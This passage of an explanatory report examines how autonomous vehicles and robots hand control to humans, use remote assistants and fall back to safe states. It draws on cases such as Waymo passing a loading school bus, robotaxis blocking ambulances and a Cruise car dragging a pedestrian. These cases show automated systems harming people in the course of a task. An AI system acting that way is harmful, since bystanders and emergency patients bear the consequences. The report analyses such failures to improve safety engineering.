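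4. The system checks that the person is in a position to use the controls, is looking at the relevant areas and has responded appropriately.
5. It reduces its own control gradually as the person takes over, and may increase it again if the vehicle starts to move unsafely.
6. If the person is not ready when the time runs out, the system ends the handover and brings the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition. It does the same if there was never enough time for a handover.

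If the person asked for the handover and then fails to engage, the system may simply carry on driving.

The last step is the most valuable because it protects against the slowest takeovers. A sleeping driver would cause an unplanned stop instead of a crash, if the system can stop safely from where it is. The fourth step is also better than checking for a hand on the wheel, which shows only where the hand is.

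The proposals have gaps, though. They would suspend the vehicle's entertainment but not a film on the person's phone, and holding a device was one of the largest causes of delay in the 2019 analysis. During the gradual transfer in the fifth step, the person and the system briefly share control, so the person may be unsure how much they are steering. The whole sequence also depends on the system detecting that it needs help, which Uber's system did only 1.2 seconds before the impact. The proposals are also at an early stage. The working group that will consider further changes to the regulation planned its first meeting for 7 December 2026 in The Hague, and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

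### What evidence would show that supervision works?

A company that relies on a supervisor should first list the failures it expects the supervisor to catch and note which ones trigger an alert from the robot. For each failure, it should work out how late the supervisor can intervene and still prevent harm, allowing for the time the robot needs to stop. If the supervisor is remote, the data link adds further delay. A hospital robot moving at 1 metre per second travels almost 3 metres during an average takeover, which may be acceptable in an empty corridor but not beside a patient on crutches.

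Testers should then introduce silent failures after long uneventful periods, in a simulator or on a closed course. The participants should be ordinary supervisors who work shifts of normal length and do not know whether or when a failure will come. Testers should report how many interventions came before the deadline, came too late or never came, and whether any created a new danger. A small test is weak evidence, because if one takeover in 20 failed, 30 tests in a row would still succeed about 21% of the time.

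Records from real operation are necessary too, because people may behave differently when they know they are in a test, but these records are harder to interpret. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* points out that many Level 2 drivers step in without any request, so researchers have no obvious moment from which to time the response. A log of interventions contains only the problems that the supervisor noticed. To count the hazards that the supervisor missed, someone else has to review a random sample of the video, including trips on which nothing seemed to go wrong.

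## What can a remote assistant do when the robot asks for help?

A remote assistant starts watching the robot only when it asks for help, unlike a supervisor, who may miss a failure after hours of watching. The assistant can identify an object, approve a plan or suggest a route, which may be enough to get the robot moving again. However, a wrong answer can restart a robot that had correctly stopped, and a team that copes easily on a normal day can fall far behind when many robots ask for help at the same time.

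### One request from start to finish

Robotaxi companies have described the process in the most detail. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a vehicle that reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. Its request would go roughly like this:

1. The vehicle's software cannot determine which lane the cones close.
2. The vehicle slows down or stops, unless it can safely keep driving while it waits.
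3. It sends a specific question together with video from its cameras. The company's system passes the question to a free assistant who has qualified for that type of request.
4. The assistant looks at the live video and a 3D picture of what the vehicle has detected, and can rewind to see what happened earlier. They then answer the question or propose a path.
5. The vehicle checks the answer against what its sensors detect at that moment, because the scene may have changed.
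6. It either follows the advice or rejects it. If it cannot continue at all, a roadside crew has to collect it.

The vehicle also needs a safe response if no answer comes. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told US Senator Edward Markey that Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires that a missing answer not affect a truck's safety. A truck that gets no answer might pull off the freeway, for example. In its letter to Markey, Waymo said that answers take "a matter of seconds" on average and that the vehicle usually resolves its question before the assistant replies. In one case, a Waymo vehicle delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

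Remote assistance depends on the robot recognising that it needs help. In April 2026, a Tesla robotaxi drove into a construction zone in Austin, Texas, and got stuck. Yoshida reports in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question* that the passenger had to call a remote operator and that the car took about four minutes to get out. A robot may also ask for help but act before it gets an answer. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, describes how a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco alerted its operations centre after a crash with a pedestrian. The car had misdiagnosed the crash and began to pull over at once, dragging the pedestrian underneath it.

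Remote assistance works best when the vehicle can afford to stand still. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, point out that a remote driver can take over before a moving vehicle reaches a difficult place, whereas an assistant can help only once the vehicle has stopped. That stop may itself obstruct traffic. They conclude that remote driving suits long or fast-changing problems better, and that assistance needs less from the network. (Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving.) They also list four kinds of assistance, which differ in what can go wrong:

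| Kind of help | What the assistant does | How a mistake could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Perception modification | Identifies an object or signal | The vehicle makes a sensible plan from a false description of the scene |
| Collaborative path planning | Chooses or approves one of the vehicle's plans | The vehicle carries out a bad plan that it would otherwise have held back |
| Waypoint guidance | Marks points for the vehicle to drive through | The points lead into a closed road |
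| Trajectory guidance | Draws the path | The path passes too close to someone the vehicle has not detected |

### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo robotaxi came the other way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence:

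1. The robotaxi stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The robotaxi sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, this time in the lane next to the robotaxi.
5. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed.

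Nobody was hurt. The NTSB released this account in March 2026. In September it still listed the account as preliminary and had not determined a probable cause. The agency has not explained why the assistant answered no. The four cars that had already driven past may have made the bus look inactive, but that is a guess.

Waymo had just repaired a different fault that had a similar result. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes robotaxis that stopped or slowed for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on to clear the road. Waymo updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. In January the software stopped the car and the human's answer set it moving again, so a repair to the software's yielding behaviour could not have prevented it.

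The violations continued. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026 to determine whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. The number of incidents that involved a remote assistant is not public, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the main problem is the software or the remote assistants' advice.

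The robotaxi could reject advice, but that did not help in January, probably because the advice concerned how to interpret the scene. A vehicle can reject a path that runs into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. Here the lane was presumably clear, and the only reason to stay stopped was that the bus was loading children. Hans and Walter explain that an assistant's input replaces the vehicle's own perception, while the rest of the software runs as before. Once the assistant had answered that there was no active school bus, the planning software had no input that would keep the robotaxi stopped.

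A designer can reduce this risk by giving the vehicle's own estimate some weight. Suppose that the software puts the chance of an active school bus at 90%, and that assistants answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the bus is active after all is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

That chance is far too high to drive past children, even though the assistant is right 99 times in 100. If a second assistant also answered no, and the two made mistakes independently, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. But their mistakes might not be independent, because both would be looking at the same video. A needless wait holds up traffic for a minute or so, while passing the bus at the wrong time could kill a child, so the vehicle should require stronger evidence to pass a school bus than to stay behind it.

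### What seven companies disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox. His staff published the results in March as *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help.

Waymo argued that a raw count of requests would mislead, since its vehicles resolve most of them without an answer. That is a fair objection, but Waymo could publish the number of answers that changed what a vehicle did. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. The mix of requests has changed, but these percentages don't show whether the total has gone up or down.

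The companies did disclose some figures for one-way latency between vehicle and assistant:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not disclosed |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | Not disclosed |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not disclosed |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Not disclosed | 333 ms |
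| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Markey's staff treated the higher latency figures as a danger, citing Neumeier's finding that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving unsafe. They also acknowledged that no research has established a limit for remote assistance. Remote driving is a weak comparison because an assistant does not steer. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 35 cm in 250 ms but 14 metres in 10 seconds, so the time an assistant takes to look and answer matters much more than the delay in the link. The companies disclosed much less about this response time than about latency.

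Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with assistants abroad. About half of the roughly 70 it has on duty at any time are in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence, not an American one. Waymo trains them on US road rules, and only a US team handles crashes and dealings with the police. Markey's staff consider this arrangement risky, and an assistant who has never seen an American school bus might well misjudge one. But an assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer in Austin, so a rule about location or licences would probably not have prevented that mistake.

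Tesla's answer differed most from the others. Its operators may drive a car remotely when all other kinds of help have failed. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla's remote operators have crashed cars below that limit, so the limit makes crashes less severe but does not prevent them. Waymo also has a tool that lets its US team prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but said it had never used the tool outside training.

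### Who is responsible for a wrong answer?

The companies maintain that the vehicle's software always drives and remains responsible for safety, while assistants only supply information that the software may reject. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". The companies rely on SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case*, which an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, issued in 2023. The document separates assistance from remote driving and excludes safety-critical functions from the assistant's work.

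The vehicle has to avoid people and obstacles by itself because a remote assistant might be busy or cut off, and so cannot be relied on to prevent a collision. An assistant who had to step in to prevent crashes would be a supervisor, with all the problems of attention that supervisors have.

In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman argues that the software requests help because its confidence is too low to act alone. An assistant whose answer changes what the vehicle does has contributed to the result, and the request would be pointless if no answer could change anything. Koopman calls a person in this position a "decider", as distinct from a supervisor, who has to notice problems unprompted, and a responder, who sorts out open-ended incidents such as a crash scene. In this scheme, a decider owes reasonable care in each decision but has no duty to watch the vehicle between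 requests.

Koopman also argues that recognising a traffic light or a school bus is part of driving. SAE's definition supports this, since monitoring the surroundings is one of the six parts of the driving task it lists. In January 2024, a Waymo robotaxi ran a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, apparently while reacting to the car, but no injuries were reported.

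The two sides are closer on liability than they may seem. Koopman does not want to blame assistants, and warns that companies could use them as scapegoats for a badly designed system. *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* favors holding the manufacturer responsible for what its software does, even when the software accepts bad advice. A company that says its vehicle is responsible should have no trouble agreeing, provided it is willing to pay damages.

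Koopman and the companies still disagree about whether the assistants do safety work, which would justify rules on their training, workload and equipment. Koopman has the better case that they do. The companies' assurances are fairly convincing for cases where the assistant is silent or suggests driving into an obstacle, but they do not cover a wrong answer about what a scene means. The companies' own practices also support Koopman. Waymo tests its assistants for drugs, checks their driving records and withdraws their certification after a mistake. These measures would be excessive if the assistants' answers could do no harm.

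### How many assistants does a fleet need?

Suppose a company runs 300 delivery robots in a group of hospitals and has five assistants on duty. Each robot asks for help once every two hours on average, and an assistant takes one minute to deal with a request.

The robots send 150 requests an hour, or 2.5 a minute. At one minute each, that is enough work to keep 2.5 people busy. Engineers call this the load, a. With five assistants, each is busy half the time, but requests arrive irregularly and all five will sometimes be busy together. The Erlang C formula, which telephone engineers developed for switchboards, gives the probability that a request has to wait. For c assistants,

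P(wait) = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

With a = 2.5 and c = 5, X is 1.63 and the other terms add up to 10.86, so the probability is 1.63/12.48, or about 13%. Requests that wait do so for 24 seconds on average. If a fault stops all the lifts and 100 robots ask for help at once, the last robot gets its answer after 20 minutes, because five assistants can answer five requests a minute.

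| Assistants | Chance of waiting on a normal day | Average wait for those that wait | Time to clear 100 simultaneous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 2 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 4 | 32% | 40 seconds | 25 minutes |
| 5 | 13% | 24 seconds | 20 minutes |
| 6 | 5% | 17 seconds | 17 minutes |

Going from three assistants to six almost eliminates waiting on a normal day but only halves the time to clear the surge. The company would need 50 assistants to answer all 100 robots within two minutes, and more than 47 of them would be idle on a normal day.

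The 20-minute estimate is optimistic, since the other 200 robots would keep sending requests and stretch the time to about 35 minutes. Requests in an emergency may also take longer than a minute. If they took two minutes at the normal rate of arrival, the load would rise to 5 and the queue would tend to grow until the emergency ended.

Erlang C assumes that requests for help arrive independently of one another, as calls to a switchboard mostly do. Robots from the same company run the same software, so an event that makes one ask for help will probably do the same to every other robot that encounters it. A staffing plan based on average demand will therefore provide too few assistants in the situations where people most need the corridors clear.

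### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that they may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service and told its cars to pull over.

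The city's account is much worse. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times, and emergency crews moved at least two of them. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Both accounts can be true, because a car could cross many dark signals before it stalled at one. But a count of successful crossings doesn't show how much the stalled cars delayed emergency crews.

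The hospital example shows how this could happen to a company with plenty of staff for a normal day. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published two months later, reports about 70 assistants for 3,000 vehicles, or 43 vehicles each, which is a better ratio than the 60 robots each in the example. If 1,500 cars had each sent one request at the same moment, and each of the 70 assistants had been free to answer one a minute, the queue would have taken about 21 minutes to clear. The real queue was different because the outage lasted for hours, a car could meet another dark signal after each answer, and the assistants also served other cities.

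Answering requests in order of arrival can make a jam worse. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant might need to free a particular car first. An assistant who sees one car at a time may tell it to move when it has no room. Waymo told the city in March 2026 that it had since set up a triage system to put urgent problems first. It would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

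Waymo's other remedy was to reduce the number of requests for help. It now sends its vehicles information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This addresses the cause of the backlog and would help more than hiring a few extra assistants, but it also removes a human check that Waymo had introduced out of caution. Records of past requests could show whether the check was useful. If assistants nearly always confirmed the car's plan, and were wrong about as often as the car when they disagreed with it, Waymo loses little by dropping the check.

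The blackout also exposes a gap in the claim that a vehicle remains safe when no assistant answers. A stalled robotaxi may be safe for its passenger and everyone near it but still block an ambulance from reaching someone several streets away. Even a single car can cause problems when assistants are available. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a Waymo vehicle blocked the way at the scene of a shooting in Austin in March 2026. A police officer scanned a code on its side to reach Waymo's staff, got in, and drove it into a garage. Waymo said the whole episode took under three minutes, but that is a long delay for someone with a gunshot wound.

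### Training the assistants

In August 2026, the same industry consortium published a second guide, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026). It covers how companies train, qualify and assess assistants, and the human factors that affect their performance. Although the guide is voluntary and the United States has no federal standard for this work, its existence suggests that an assistant's performance has some bearing on safety.

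Companies differ widely in how they train remote assistants and schedule their work. Motional's training takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. Waymo certifies assistants separately for each type of request, trains them on recordings of real events and retests them every six months. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks. The work is less monotonous than continuous supervision because requests break it up, but an assistant in the eleventh hour of a night shift still has to understand an unfamiliar street within seconds.

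Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and speed. Speed matters because robots are waiting, but pressure to answer quickly could encourage guessing. Assistants would be less tempted to guess if they had a "not sure" button that kept the robot where it was and passed the question to a more experienced colleague. Training should also cover scenes in which other people are breaking the rules, as the drivers in Austin were.

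### What evidence does remote assistance need?

A company first has to show that the robot asks for help when it should. A log of the robot's requests is not enough, because it omits the times the robot should have asked but didn't, just as a supervisor's log of interventions omits the hazards the supervisor missed. Reviewers also need to examine a sample of trips on which the robot did not ask, and testers should present it with scenes in which it should ask for help.

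The company then needs to know how often assistants are wrong. The 300 hospital robots would send 3,600 requests a day, so a 1% error rate would mean 36 wrong answers. Most might only cause a detour. An overall rate would hide the dangerous ones, so the company should report errors by type of question and count wrong "go" answers separately from wrong "wait" answers. It could measure these rates by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the normal queue, so that assistants don't know which requests are tests. Tesla and Waymo already audit samples of past cases, but neither gave Markey an error rate.

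Testers should also deliberately give the robot wrong answers, in simulation or on a closed course, and count how many it rejects. Waymo says it tests every software release to confirm that its vehicles refuse unsafe paths. The wrong answers should include false statements about the scene, such as saying that a school bus's signals are off when they are on, because a check for unsafe paths may not catch those.

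The company should measure each wait from when the robot asks for help until it moves, and report the longest waits as well as the average. It should record where each robot stood, since a five-minute wait is harmless in a lay-by but not across a fire station's exit. Correa Jullian, D'Agostino and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Vehicle Safety*, derive safety measures for the remote operators of heavy vehicles by identifying the hazards in their work, which is a sensible way to decide what else to record.

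Surges in requests need a separate test, which a company can run by simulating a blackout with its real number of assistants, adding the loss of one operations centre, and counting how many robots block a road. The simulation should also assume that the mobile network is failing, since masts need power. After the San Francisco outage, Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). No company could keep enough assistants on duty to answer a whole fleet at once, so the proof would have to rest mainly on what the robots do while nobody answers. Zoox partly addresses surges by putting fewer robotaxis on the road when its assistants are too busy. This helps if demand builds up gradually, but it doesn't help cars that are already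 in junctions when a blackout starts.

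## What keeps an unattended robot safe when something fails?

An unattended robot has no operator to step in, so its own hardware and software must detect a failure and bring it to a state in which it does no harm. Engineers can prove a lot about the simple parts, such as braking for a wall the sensors can detect. It is much harder to detect that a learned controller is failing. Choosing the right response is also much harder, because a stop that protects people in a corridor may block an ambulance in a street.

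### From the fault to a safe state

Suppose the front camera of a hospital robot freezes while the robot is crossing a lift lobby, and nobody is on call. Five things have to happen:

1. **Detection.** A runtime monitor, a component that checks the robot during operation, detects that the picture has stopped changing. It should also react when every part works but the situation is unfamiliar, such as a flooded floor.
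2. **Choice of fallback.** The software picks a response that the remaining parts can carry out. Without the camera the robot should not try to reach its charging station, but its laser scanner may be good enough for it to creep to the nearest wall.
3. **Minimal risk condition.** The robot clears the lift doors and stops.
4. **Staying safe.** The brakes hold, a light warns people, and the robot does not set off again because the camera works for a second.
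5. **Recovery.** The robot restarts only after a check confirms that the fault has gone.

Someone will eventually have to repair the camera, but nobody's safety should depend on how soon that happens. A remotely assisted robot could request a person's help with the choice in the second step, but an unattended robot's software has to make that choice without help.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

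In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally drives the robot, and a decision module switches to a simple safety controller when danger is near. The robot can then use software that nobody can fully verify, such as a program that steers through a crowd, with a backup that engineers can verify, such as a short program that brakes to a standstill. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

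The safety controller can be very simple. In Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, the controller performs a preset roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). Engineers have also used Simplex in pacemakers and remote-controlled cars.

The hard part is deciding when to switch. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one rule, in which the module predicts what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more control interval and the safety controller then took over. If the predicted outcome is unsafe, the module switches to the safety controller immediately.

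For example, a hospital robot moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 1 m/s² needs 0.5 metres to stop. If the module checks ten times a second, the robot travels another 0.1 metres between checks, so the module has to switch when an obstacle is 0.6 metres away. If a wet floor halves the braking, the robot needs 1 metre to stop and the module has to switch at 1.1 metres, so a module that assumed a dry floor would switch 0.5 metres too late.

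Safety evidence for a Simplex system stays valid longer because the proof does not depend on the complex controller. A company can update its learned driving software without proving again that the robot brakes in time. *S3A* (2012) argues that the guarantee holds even if malware infects the complex controller.

The guarantee fails if the safety controller or the decision module doesn't run correctly. The original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so a computer crash that disables all three parts leaves the robot unprotected. The *S3A* design therefore puts the safety controller and decision module on a separate chip. Sensors are another shared weakness, since a decision module cannot react to a glass door that its only sensor misses. A second copy of the same learned software helps little because both copies tend to make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex*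 (2026) recommends different algorithms or kinds of sensor, and applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control.

Some useful safety controllers are too complex to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced this verification with checks during operation. They proved that this approach is safe and demonstrated it on groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, which avoided collisions even though their neural networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

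### Changing the command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the planned command completely, which can make a robot stop abruptly when a small correction would have been enough. A safety filter instead picks the safe command nearest to the planned one:

minimise |u − u_plan|² subject to ḣ(x) + αh(x) ≥ 0

Here u_plan is the planned command, u is the command the robot carries out, and x is the robot's state, such as its position. The function h(x) is the safety margin, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit, and ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes. The constant α sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin, and is unrelated to the α that stands for the operator's share of control in a blended command. The condition lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero.

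Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and must stay at least 0.5 metres away. If d is the distance to the wall, then h = d − 0.5. If u is the robot's speed towards the wall, the margin shrinks at that speed, so ḣ = −u. The condition becomes −u + α(d − 0.5) ≥ 0, or

u ≤ α(d − 0.5)

With a planned speed of 1 m/s and α = 1 per second, the filter gives these results:

| Distance to the wall | Highest safe speed | Speed the robot drives |
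|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

The filter does nothing until the robot is 1.5 metres from the wall, and then slows it smoothly.

This works only if the robot can brake as hard as the filter requires. With α = 4, the robot would keep its full speed until it was 0.75 metres from the wall, then have to brake at 4 m/s². If it could brake at only 1 m/s², it would stop 0.25 metres from the wall, half the intended distance. The designer therefore has to include the stopping distance in h or choose a smaller α.

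People make the problem harder because they move. If a visitor walks towards the robot at 1.4 m/s, the condition becomes u ≤ α(d − 0.5) − 1.4. At a distance of 1.5 metres and with α = 1, the highest safe velocity is −0.4 m/s, so the robot has to back away. If a patient's trolley is right behind the robot, no command satisfies both limits, so the designer must decide beforehand what the robot will do. Standing still is probably best, since the visitor can see the robot and walk around it.

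### Detecting that a learned controller is failing

A safety filter can keep a robot arm from hitting a shelf, but not from dropping a tray or picking up the wrong box. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, often make such mistakes. *SAFE* (2025) reports success rates of 80–90% on tasks the models were trained on and 30–60% on new ones. Researchers therefore add a small program that reads the model's internal signals, or its inputs and outputs, and computes a failure score several times during a task. The robot raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

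Researchers set the threshold for many of these detectors with conformal prediction. In its simplest form, they run the robot until it has, for example, 99 successful attempts, and record the highest score in each. They sort these scores from lowest to highest and, for a false alarm rate of at most 10%, use the 90th as the threshold. The highest score in a new successful attempt is equally likely to fall anywhere in this ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 10% of the time. A stricter limit needs more data, and a 1% limit needs at least 99 successes.

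Some detectors use a threshold that changes during the task, because a score that is normal while the gripper closes may indicate a problem while the arm moves through empty space. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates such a threshold from the average score at each step and the usual spread around it.

The guarantee limits only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It also assumes that new attempts resemble the ones used for calibration, as *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) acknowledges. That assumption fails in unfamiliar situations, where a robot most needs the detector.

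Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, measured how much this matters. They counted a failure as caught only if the alarm came no later than the mistake itself. In 14 simulated experiments with a false alarm limit of 20%, their detector performed as follows:

| How they set the threshold | False alarms, familiar tasks | Failures caught in time, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Failures caught in time, new tasks |
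|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on false alarms only | 19.2% | 72.9% | 37.2% | 61.8% |
| Limit on false alarms, and at least 35% of failures caught | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |

The second method gave no threshold in half the experiments because the data could not support both guarantees, so the second row covers only the other half. This result is still useful because a company learns before deployment that its data are insufficient. But even where the method gave a threshold, the detector missed almost two-thirds of the failures on new tasks or caught them too late.

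Two studies from 2025 found similar limits. In simulation, *SAFE* gave a failed attempt a higher score than a successful one about 82% of the time on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained detectors on successful attempts only. Their best detectors averaged about 76% balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) in simulation and 74% on real robots. Guessing would give 50%. When the robot had to fold a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula, many detectors flagged most attempts, including successful ones.

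False alarms would be a bigger problem in a hospital than in these experiments. Podolinsky and colleagues' simulated robot failed in 58% of its attempts, so most alarms were correct. Suppose a hospital robot has the detector from the first row of the table and fails in 1% of its deliveries. Over 1,000 deliveries on familiar tasks, the detector would catch about seven of the ten failures in time and raise about 190 false alarms. If each alarm caused an emergency stop, the stops might well do more harm than the failures.

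These detectors are also limited by how quickly they can respond. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector adds almost no delay, but it produces a new score only when the model plans its next movements, which was every 0.4 seconds in the simulation. A robot moving at 1 m/s covers 40 cm in that time. An older method that Xu and colleagues tested took 1.45 seconds per score and usually raised its alarm after a successful attempt would have finished. These detectors are good enough to make a robot pause, retry or slow down, but collision avoidance should not depend on them.

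### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. A human driver in a Nissan had hit her first and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from an investigation that Cruise commissioned:

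| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The pedestrian crosses the robotaxi's lane, and the robotaxi accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane. Braking at this moment would have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
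| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies the crash as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see it pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software reacts to a spinning wheel by slowing the car to a stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest with a tyre on her legs |

The first stop was the right fallback, but the software ended it after a twentieth of a second, and the car then dragged the woman trapped underneath. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software selected between staying put and pulling over based on who was involved in the collision, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It had classified this crash as a side impact, so it pulled the car over. Pulling over was meant to reach a minimal risk condition, but it greatly increased the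 risk to the woman.

The investigators found no hardware or software fault. Koopman calls the problem a functional insufficiency, meaning the parts worked as designed but the design could not cope with the situation. A monitor that checks only for broken parts would not have detected the problem. The wheel-slip check did not detect that a person was trapped, but it still helped because the robotaxi might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

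Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without approval from the remote staff. An unattended robot has nobody to ask, so the equivalent rule would be that after any collision that might involve a person, it stays put until someone at the scene releases it. This rule would leave more vehicles blocking traffic. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman suggests that earlier complaints about blocked lanes may have led Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly. The stricter rule still seems right, because moving a car with someone underneath can kill that person, while a blocked lane usually delays other people by a few minutes.

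Cruise recalled all 950 affected systems and wrote a software update that would have kept the car stationary after this crash. When it filed the recall report in November 2023, it had installed the update only in its supervised test fleet. It planned to update the driverless cars before they returned to service. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so ordinary road testing would be very unlikely to reveal the problem before deployment.

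### When a stopped robot blocks an ambulance

Staying put can endanger people who are nowhere near the vehicle, as in the San Francisco blackout. The Waymo robotaxi that blocked an ambulance after the shooting in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026 stopped in the middle of a street about eight minutes after the first emergency call, an ambulance commander told city officials. The Austin Chronicle reported that the ambulance had to take another route. The car was on its way to collect a passenger, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026).

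The delay seems not to have harmed anyone. The head of the ambulance service told FOX 7 Austin that the first crew arrived within 57 seconds, that more than 20 ambulances and other units responded, and that he did not believe the robotaxi had affected any patient. If only one ambulance had been available, the same stop could have been much more serious.

In July 2026, NHTSA reported a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews. In its letter to developers, quoted in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), the agency described vehicles that drove into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and flashing lights. It called this a "functional insufficiency" too. Texas has since tightened its rules, and the new requirements include emergency response plans, according to EMS1's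 *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

A fallback should account for where the robot stops as well as how quickly. A car that cannot continue could choose a parking space over the kerb, and the kerb over a traffic lane, unless it has just hit someone. It also has to keep sensing after it stops so that it can make way for an emergency vehicle. Similarly, a hospital robot that stops for a resuscitation team has to keep sensing and move again if the corridor is too narrow for their trolley to pass.

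### A robot that falls when its power is cut

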